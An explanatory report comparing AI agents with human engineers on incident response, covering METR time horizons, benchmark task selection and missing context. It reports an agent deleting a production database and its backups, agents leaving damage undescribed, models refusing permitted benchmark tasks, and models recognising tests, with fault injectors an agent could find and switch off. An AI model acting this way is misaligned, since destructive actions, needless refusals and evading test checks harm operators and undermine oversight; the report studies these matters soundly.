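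The most doubtful assumption is that the person still needs 40 minutes after the agent has failed. Agents probably resolve the easier incidents and leave the harder ones. Suppose a person would take 20 minutes on each of the 60% of incidents that the agent can handle, and 70 minutes on each of the other 40%. The person's average over all incidents is still 40 minutes, but trying the agent first averages 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 38. The saving shrinks from 14 minutes to two, and five minutes of damage per failure would cancel it. Good notes from the agent could shorten the person's work after a failure.

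But agents don't always leave good notes. Kaya and colleagues tested small open-weight models on database tasks that contained hazards. In at least a fifth of the cases where an agent did damage, it failed to describe the damage usefully, usually because it had used up its permitted steps. An engineer who takes over then has to work out both what was originally wrong and what the agent changed.

Occasionally a failure causes much more than an hour of damage. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. A day is 1,440 minutes, so one such accident in about every 41 failures, or about every 103 incidents, would cancel the agent's whole advantage in the original example. A small pilot could easily miss a risk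 of this size.

Companies can reduce the damage without a better model. When Kaya and colleagues used scripts to make common mistakes on four relational databases, the vendors' minimum recommended backups were enough to restore all the protected data that was lost. Companies can also page the engineer at once and let the agent only investigate and propose a repair, although every alert then wakes somebody. If the agent still finds the repair within 10 minutes in 60% of incidents, the engineer can approve it immediately, and the other outages last 40 minutes, the average outage is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 minutes.

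### Which human advantages remain with newer models?

The human lead in safe database repair is large and well measured, but its present size is unknown. The two specialised database agents in DBA-Bench ran on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. In *DIAGDBENCH*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newer ones on 454 database problems. GPT-6 Astra came first with a score of 56.24, and most other agents scored below 45. This score combines database recovery with a language model's grade for the agent's report, so it can't be compared with DBA-Bench's 17.9%. Zhao, Kang and colleagues also selected problems that were difficult for an earlier agent. Their results suggest that database repair is still hard for the newest models, but they don't show how close those models are to a human administrator.

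People are also clearly better than recent models at writing queries for time-series databases, which store the metrics that engineers search during an incident. In *TQTS-Bench* (2026), people scored 87.3% on a random tenth of the questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 49.0% and GPT-6 Sol 46.4% on the whole benchmark. The difference in samples could explain a few points, as it did in ARFBench, but hardly the 38-point gap between people and Claude Opus 5. However, query writing is a narrow skill, and an agent working on a live system can often correct a query after seeing an error or an empty result.

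People's advantage in reading incident graphs may be due to older models and restrictive harnesses. It was already small against GPT-5 on the same questions, and GPT-5.5 did better when it could run code. The FactoryBench result is also hard to extend to current models because it dates from May 2026 and only one expert took part.

These scores don't show whether agents or people restore service sooner. Agents in Incident-Arena typically began the right repair within minutes, which would be quick for an engineer just woken by an alert. But many never completed a lasting repair, and there are no human times on those tasks for comparison.

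## What does a time horizon measured in human hours tell us?

Human working time can also measure how difficult a task is. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are good evidence of how fast AI is improving at self-contained software problems, but much weaker evidence of how long an agent can work, how quickly it finishes or how it would do on call.

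### From timed people to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit evaluator METR, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt matters less than in an ordinary average.

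Each agent then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The formula that METR uses can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar ones.

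Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 goes through all three points, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A shallower curve with the same 50% horizon but β = 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent works on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a week on call with 40 unrelated half-hour incidents is not a 20-hour task, and no time horizon shows whether an agent could get through that week. A single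 incident in which every fix exposes another fault would count as a long task, and METR gives this kind of debugging as its typical example.

### Progress up to November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

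Models are weaker where the work depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because models learn coding and mathematics by trial and error with automatic checks, which is harder to do when success is vague or slow to confirm. Incident response gives both fast and slow feedback. The online shop's error rate drops within minutes of a good repair, but it may take months to find out whether the postmortem drew the right lesson.

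The figures from 2025 are now only of historical interest. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. When METR later enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Neither model had changed, so differences of this size between estimates from two task sets are weak evidence about the models.

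### What does the 50% horizon imply about higher reliability?

An operator would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter ones. Assume that an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake (a constant hazard) for each unit of task length. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h hours, just as a radioactive substance decays:

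success rate = 2^(−t/h).

Setting the success probability to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For 99% it gives about 0.014h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. In Ord's model, requiring high reliability greatly shortens the horizon, even if the agent never gets worse as the task goes on.

The 80% horizons METR measured are much shorter than the model predicts. The table uses the first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and METR's later analysis of Claude Opus 4.6.

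| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

In both cases the measured figure is about 30% of the predicted one. If the same ratio held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about 2.6 hours instead of 8.7. This is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from older models and an older set of tasks.

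Part of the discrepancy comes from how METR fits the curve. METR calculated the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 before correcting a modelling mistake that had made all the curves too shallow. Agents also fail some very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.30, close to Ord's 0.32.

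METR also tried a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's model as a special case but allows the risk per hour to rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as the logistic curve. After a correction for errors in the human times, the Weibull estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, so the risk per hour still seems to fall as tasks get longer.

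A mix of tasks can produce this pattern even if agents don't become more careful during long tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Each group follows Ord's model exactly, but across all tasks the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 43 minutes, a ratio of 0.15.

The comparison is harder to make for newer models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours. Under a constant hazard, that would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. But when METR added the model to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

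None of these curves is a reliable way to estimate 99% horizons. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives about ten minutes, while extending METR's logistic curve gives 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### A typical task or a random one?

An agent can reach a 50% success rate by having an even chance on every task or by always solving the same half of them. METR's data fall between these two cases. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

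A company that gives an agent a random task of that length has roughly even odds of success, but after a few attempts it may learn that the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails at that particular task. If GPT-5 passed half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, its chance of solving a random task twice in a row would be about 42%, compared with 25% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

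The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a five-minute incident isn't necessarily safer to give an agent than a 25-minute one.

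### How good are the human times?

METR's set of 228 tasks included 31 of eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times. A researcher estimated the length of the others, sometimes with an expert's help, because METR had no successful human attempt to time. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer, and their lengths are also estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore probably depends heavily on judgments about how long people would take.

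Money is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The calculation assumes everyone succeeds, which is optimistic for tasks that take most of a working week.

METR compared estimated task lengths with measured times where it had both, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 27 hours could plausibly take seven hours or more than 100. Single human attempts were only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of three. These errors partly cancel over many tasks, but not at the top of the range, because the tasks that appear longest tend to have overestimated lengths. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25–40%, though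 METR considers anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible.

Another objection is that METR times only the people who succeed. Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish in one, two and four hours, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. But if the two who gave up would have needed more than eight hours, the median for all five is four. This is the same error as averaging only an agent's successful repairs, except that here it makes the task look easier and the AI's achievement smaller. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

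The people's motivation could push the result in the opposite direction. A contractor with no stake in the project may work more slowly than an engineer whose own service is failing, whatever they are told about speed. Slow work makes tasks look longer, so the AI that completes them looks more capable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR's sample of people is very small and drawn from its own peers. METR acknowledges that its contractors lack the context of people who already know a project, which probably inflates the times further.

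The usual reply is that a constant error doesn't affect the trend. If everyone worked at half speed, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals about four months of progress. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

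This reply works if the error is constant, but it may not be. If contractors lose focus in a 20-hour task but not in a 20-minute one, METR overestimates the growth as well as the level. If METR gives the hardest tasks to its best people, it underestimates the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test the second possibility and has asked METR for the data. A hospital or bank that wants to know what an agent can do today also cares about the level, and a factor of 2.3 in either direction is a large error.

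### Why the top of the range is so uncertain

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. When a model solves most of the long tasks in a sample, that sample contains little data on where its success would drop to 50%. None of the 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval was mostly extrapolation.

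A handful of tasks can also change the estimate. Without the tasks METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7, largely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real record. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted logistic curve steeper. More sensibly, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

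METR responds that most reasonable changes to the method give estimates within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. This supports the broad trend, since a twofold error is small compared with growth from minutes to many hours, but it doesn't help much with ranking two models with horizons of 20 and 27 hours.

### Comparing people and AI at the same length

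METR's current method sets the bar at a 50% success rate and doesn't account for human failures. An alternative is to find the task length at which an agent and people succeed equally often. The agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than that, and less reliable on longer ones.

The crossing point depends strongly on how good we assume the people are. The agent from the first example has h = 2 hours and β = 1. If people have a 50% horizon of four hours and a shallower curve, with β = 0.5, both succeed in 67% of attempts at one-hour tasks, so the crossing point is one hour. But if the people who were timed were poorly motivated, and good engineers could handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate, the engineers' 50% horizon would be eight hours. The crossing point would then fall to 30 minutes, where both succeed in 80% of attempts.

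The crossing point can move much further when the two curves are almost parallel. If β = 0.8 for people and the curves again cross at one hour, the same doubling moves the crossing point to less than four minutes. Comparing the curves is more meaningful than using a fixed 50% bar, but it requires human success rates at least as trustworthy as the human times. Success rates from unmotivated contractors would make the agent look better relative to people than it is.

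METR has also proposed comparing AI agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run.

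The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Unlike a time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of failed ideas, which took up most of the volunteers' time. But the results come from a single project, the human costs are very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

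For incident response, the calculation would also have to include the cost of the outage. If the online shop loses $500 in sales every minute, an agent that costs $3 per attempt but takes ten minutes longer than an engineer adds $5,000 in lost sales. Forty minutes of an engineer's time would cost about $100 at the hourly rate METR assumed.

### How much carries over to incidents?

Very few of METR's tasks resemble incident response. The tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR's original paper, quoted by Witkin, acknowledges several differences from ordinary work: no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and in very few does a mistake have severe consequences. The shop's incident had all three features. Another team had caused the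 problem, several services competed for 40 connections, and a wrong command could have deleted 18,000 payment confirmations.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but were at different levels, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. Even in AI research, which is much closer to METR's tasks than operations work is, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on internal tasks of two to four hours. An engineering team therefore has no good reason to expect a 27-hour horizon on its own incidents.

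Researchers could measure a time horizon for incident response by timing engineers on a large set of realistic failures, but they would need to interpret the times carefully. In the shop's incident, 33 minutes passed between the first alert and full recovery. For 18 of those minutes, the error rate was already normal and the engineer was letting the queue drain slowly. Waiting makes an incident longer without making the diagnosis harder, so the total time would overstate how hard the fault was to find. It also wouldn't show why waiting is hard for agents, which is that they have to keep watching the service and leave the repaired system alone.

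## How do task selection and missing context distort the comparison?

Comparisons between agents and people depend on which incidents the researchers choose and what each side knows beforehand. An agent that resolves 81% of a company's incidents may score 60% on a benchmark with a different mix of incidents. Most rules for choosing test tasks make the tests easier than real incidents, but researchers also pick tasks because current models fail them, which lowers the scores. In a small METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code.

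### How a failure becomes a test task

A failure can become a test task only if researchers can produce it on demand and a program can check the result. These and similar requirements leave out many real incidents:

| A test task must | This leaves out | Likely effect on agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| fail the same way every time | intermittent faults and failures that need real scale | higher |
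| return to normal afterwards | permanent loss of data | higher |
| have a repair that works | incidents that nobody knows how to fix | higher |
| have an automatic check | decisions that need judgment, such as what to tell customers | higher |
| have one known cause | chains of several causes | mostly higher |
| defeat current models | incidents that agents already handle | lower |

Tian and colleagues add a fault to SRE-Marathon's catalogue only if injecting it causes the intended failure and the system recovers afterwards. Filters like this help both people and agents, so they distort the comparison only when they help one more than the other.

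Limiting a benchmark to incidents with one cause may raise agents' scores. Fu and colleagues report that agents passed 31.4% of trials on Incident-Arena's twelve multi-fault tasks and 47.8% on the eight single-fault tasks. With only single-fault tasks, the benchmark's average would have been 48% instead of 38%. The number of faults may not explain the whole gap, because every task on the business-administration application has several faults, and that application may be harder for other reasons.

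Real incidents often have more than one cause. *AutoARTS*, an analysis of over 2,000 incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, concludes that a single root cause can't capture everything that contributed. At the online shop, the new connection limit set off the outage, but checkout made it worse by resending its requests, and no rule rejected a limit below peak demand. A report listing all three causes would help the company most, but a benchmark with one labelled cause might mark it down, which is one way the filter can lower scores.

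Choosing tasks that current models fail is a bigger problem for a comparison with people, because it selects against only one side. Suppose an agent and an engineer each resolve 60 of 100 incidents, and the agent's successes are unrelated to the engineer's. If a researcher keeps only the 40 incidents the agent failed, the engineer scores 60% (24 of 40) and the agent scores zero, although they did equally well on the full set. A newer model that fails on different incidents will also score well above zero, even if it is no better overall, so the benchmark exaggerates progress too.

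Real benchmarks, including Incident-Arena, use milder versions of this filter. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, according to a note by a main author of its time-horizon paper (METR, 2026).

A model's result can also depend heavily on a few tasks of the right length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six tasks of two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of them came from cybersecurity contests, and the model solved none. A developer could therefore have raised its model's time horizon considerably by training on such contests.

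The format of the task also matters. METR found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. Agents may therefore look more capable in a test that supplies telemetry as text than in one where they have to click through dashboards.

### Do injected faults resemble real causes?

Even a set of well-made tasks can contain the wrong proportions of faults. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) provides a useful reference, based on severe incidents in a large cloud service. Tian and colleagues reproduce its breakdown of causes: code bugs 27.0%, failures of other services that this one depends on 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment 13.2%, configuration bugs 12.5%, database or network problems 10.5%, and authentication 4.6%. Code and configuration bugs together account for 39.5%.

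Some benchmarks, such as MicroRemed, contain hardly any of these bugs. Clark and colleagues note that MicroRemed takes all its faults from Chaos Mesh, a tool that kills pods or drops packets. SRE-Marathon's catalogue has too many code and configuration bugs, at 61%, but its program corrects for this by drawing faults in roughly the proportions that Ghosh and colleagues found. In R2Act, the benchmark of recovery plans, the DNS faults that defeated every model make up 32% of incidents, which is three times the share of database and network problems combined in the cloud service.

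Faults in a test cluster can differ from real ones even when the mix of fault types is the same. When a real dependency fails, it may belong to another company, and the right response may be to phone that company. In a test cluster, the fault is usually somewhere the agent can reach.

The reference is a selected sample. According to Satarin (2023), whose slides summarise the study, Ghosh and colleagues examined 152 incidents at Microsoft Teams, choosing only severe ones with a complete postmortem. This leaves out the minor problems that wake engineers most often. The 39.5% represents 60 incidents and has a margin of error of about ±8 points. The mix of incidents may also have changed since 2022. Clark and colleagues cite a report that AI-written code introduces 1.7 times as many defects as code written by people.

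### One agent, three scores

The proportions matter because agents are much better at some incidents than at others. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of routine incidents and 30% of novel ones, while an engineer resolves 75% and 65%. Their overall scores depend on how much weight the routine incidents get:

| Weighting | Weight of routine incidents | Agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with an even mix | 50% | 60% | 70% |
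| The company's incidents | 85% | 81% | 73.5% |
| The company's outage minutes | 30% | 48% | 68% |

The agent's score at the company, for example, is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%. The agent beats the engineer where routine cases make up more than 70% of incidents and loses below that share. A benchmark can therefore rank the two in the wrong order for a particular company, even if it measures both success rates perfectly.

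The last row assumes that novel incidents cause 70% of the outage minutes. Since they make up only 15% of incidents, each must last about 13 times as long as a routine one on average. That difference is large but possible if most routine incidents end in ten minutes and a novel one can last more than two hours. Under this assumption, the agent resolves four in five incidents, but they account for only 48% of the downtime. The share is even lower if the agent tends to resolve the shorter incidents within each group.

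The number of incidents is more useful for estimating how often the company can avoid waking an engineer, while outage minutes better reflect what customers experience.

Claude Code's score on SREGym depends heavily on the mix of problems. Only 13 of the benchmark's 90 problems (14%) are new kinds of failure. Without background noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired the failure in 28% of its runs on these problems and in about 66% of its runs on the other 77. Its published score is 60.7%, but it would have been 47% if half the problems had been new kinds of failure.

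### A newcomer's time and an owner's time

The human side of a comparison depends just as much on who takes the test. METR measured this with real issues from one of its own code repositories, which staff had fixed as part of their normal work. It then asked outside contractors to fix the same issues. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give both times for four pieces of work:

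| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | ready to use |
| Change the weights in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | needed changes |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | ready to use |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | usable, with small flaws |

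This is the whole basis for the often-quoted figure of 5 to 18 times. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's work still needed changes when timing ended. The third contractor also worked on a slightly different version of the issue.

The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the project than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. A second small comparison, using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, suggests the same. Annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the project. Four tasks in the shortest category, which METR counted as about four minutes each, took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average. Two tasks that METR counted as two hours each took them about 2 hours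 and 12 minutes.

If missing context adds a mostly fixed amount of time, it matters much less for long tasks. A newcomer who needs 80 extra minutes would take 17 times as long as the owner on a five-minute issue but only 1.3 times as long on a four-hour one. METR can't confirm this from its own repository because it has no contractor time for the one long issue, which took a maintainer almost four hours. Many incidents are short, like the online shop's, and on those a newcomer could take many times as long as an owner.

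The same agent can therefore look fast or slow, depending on the person it is compared with. If it fixed the plotting step in 20 minutes, it would be four times as fast as the contractor but take four times as long as the maintainer. The choice of person can also reverse a decision about whether to let the agent try first. The earlier threshold of 25%, for an agent that takes ten minutes and does no harm, assumed an engineer who needs 40 minutes. If a newcomer needs 40 minutes but the service's owner needs only 12, the agent has to succeed in more than 83% of incidents to be worth trying before the owner.

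The right human comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. In Filan's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, David Rein of METR argues for timing people who would naturally do the task, because a random person's time would not be very informative. For incidents, that usually means an engineer who knows the system, though on-call engineers also get alerts for services they have never worked on. METR recommends interpreting a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

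Context also affects how people grade work. When METR's maintainers graded solutions to these issues, their scores had correlations of 88–91%, while contractors' scores had correlations of 50–60%. An outsider may therefore be poor at judging whether a repair is good enough, as well as slow to make one.

### When the agent has the context

An agent can also have information that the person lacks. Suppose an online shop's agent can search the shop's runbooks (written repair procedures) and old postmortems. According to one page, whoever is investigating should compare the pool limit with its value in the previous release whenever every connection is busy and the database is idle. The agent traces the fault to the limit in three minutes. A contractor without the page needs 40 minutes, and the shop's own engineer, who wrote the page, needs five. Comparing the agent with the contractor therefore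 mostly measures the value of the page.

In R2Act, models chose fewer invalid actions when their prompts included retrieved reference material. If that material contains an earlier case of the same fault, the agent may only have to copy the old repair. Copying a repair is useful to a company whose incidents repeat, but it is weak evidence that the agent can diagnose faults.

In most benchmarks, though, the agent is the newcomer. Kwa and colleagues gave the repository issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' completion times better than the maintainers'. None of the models fully completed the ten-file comment task in about 30 attempts, though a maintainer needed less than five minutes. The models knew the tools, which the contractors often had to look up, but struggled with the larger codebase. Current models are much stronger, but nobody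 has published a repeat of this experiment with them.

Missing context can even make an agent refuse a task. Models sometimes refused Incident-Arena's tasks for cybersecurity reasons, and Fu and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure if it persisted after three retries. The company's own engineers would already know they had permission to do the work.

### What makes a task messy?

METR has tried to measure how far its tasks differ from ordinary work. Three of its staff and contractors marked each task of a minute or more for the presence or absence of 16 "messiness" factors and added up the marks. Several of the factors could have come from a description of incident response:

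| Factor | What it means | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker worker could easily do permanent damage early on | Deleting 18,000 payment confirmations |
| Hard to reset | Nobody can easily restore the starting state | Restarting the database cuts off payments |
| Changing environment | Things change even if the worker does nothing | Traffic rises and the backlog grows |
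| Unclear causes | The worker can't easily separate the effects of an action from other events | Errors may fall because of a repair or because traffic dropped |
| No means of checking | The task provides no test of the answer | Nobody has defined "recovered" |
| Information seeking | The worker must find facts that nobody could know beforehand | The list of recent changes |
| Real-time coordination | The worker must deal with other people or processes as they act | Another team shipped the change |

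The other nine include novelty, limited resources, unstated standards and opponents who exploit mistakes. A real incident like the shop's would also get a mark for coming from real life, bringing its total to eight. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above eight.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to what task length predicted. If this held for incidents, agents would succeed at an eight-factor incident about 39 points less often than at an average METR task of the same length. This estimate is rough because messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length. METR also chose the factors partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, so they may hinder newer models less.

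On tasks shorter than an hour, agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. This suggests that agents were worse at messy work but improving at a similar pace. It doesn't show that they improved as quickly at handling incidents, because even the messier half included no task with a messiness score above eight.

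Messiness can also hurt people more than agents. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the question less specific. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which didn't quite match the name of the report, and then guessed. When the question no longer included the name, o1 searched more widely. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that every realistic complication favours people.

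### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

Witkin thinks these problems make METR's results almost worthless for comparing models with people. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low success rates partly reflect length. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

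Witkin also found that, of the 35 task families he could match to METR's main source of tasks, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. Models may have seen some of them in training. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven, which gives an idea of the possible effect. That drop equals less than three months of progress at the current rate.

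Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people METR timed. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. Witkin concludes that most had a reason to work slowly, which would inflate the times and make AI look more capable.

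Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive. Successful attempts earned a bonus, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving to an easier task. Contractors gain from working slowly only if no better-paid task is available. Stopping early in either way makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. People's 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low because contractors had this incentive to guess or give up.

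*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes errors in both directions. The contributor expects the measured times to be slightly too low, because people could drop tasks that were going badly, and trusts the estimated times even less. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under test conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester. Both the contributor and the playtester earned more if the number was higher.

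METR did not comment before Witkin's essay appeared. In its January 2026 note, METR responded to "various criticisms" without naming him. It conceded that the best engineers would be faster than the people it timed and that different reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than 25%. But METR maintains that the trend is sound, because random errors in the human times hardly affect it and the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths.

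Witkin replies that the errors may not be random. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, METR has overestimated how quickly horizons grow. The contractor times above suggest the reverse, since the newcomers lost proportionally more time on short tasks, but six tasks are too few to be sure.

The size of the possible error depends on the range of task lengths. Suppose METR overestimates the longest tasks tenfold relative to the shortest. Over a 10,000-fold range, the real growth is then 1,000-fold, or about 10 doublings instead of 13.3, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 9.3 months, which is still fast. Over the 16-fold range from one hour to 16 hours, an overestimate of only twofold at the top has the same effect, because it leaves three doublings instead of four. METR's note reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham,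 that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

In replies to readers of Transformer, Witkin argues that we should learn nothing from METR's graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering. That seems too strong, since even a tenfold error in the measured time horizons would leave rapid growth over six years. His critique is much more convincing as a warning against treating a time horizon as the number of hours a particular company's engineers would need for the same tasks.

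### Familiar applications and recognisable tests

Tests on public applications can overstate how well an agent would do against a company's own staff. Online Boutique, TrainTicket and the two open-source products in Incident-Arena all have public code, so a model may have learned their structure in training, while a contractor may be seeing TrainTicket's 41 services for the first time. At a real company, the engineers know the private system and the model has never seen it.

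Fu and colleagues inject new faults into the public products and block access to code-hosting sites, so an agent can't look up the original code during a trial. But a model can still use what it learned about those products in training. None of these benchmarks measures how much that helps, for example by renaming every service and rerunning the same faults.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example of a test and one of real use, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. They therefore strip their instructions of formatting and phrases that could give the test away. Other benchmarks leave more obvious clues. Clark and colleagues report that in AIOpsLab and ITBench the fault injectors run as identifiable pods, which an agent can find and switch off.

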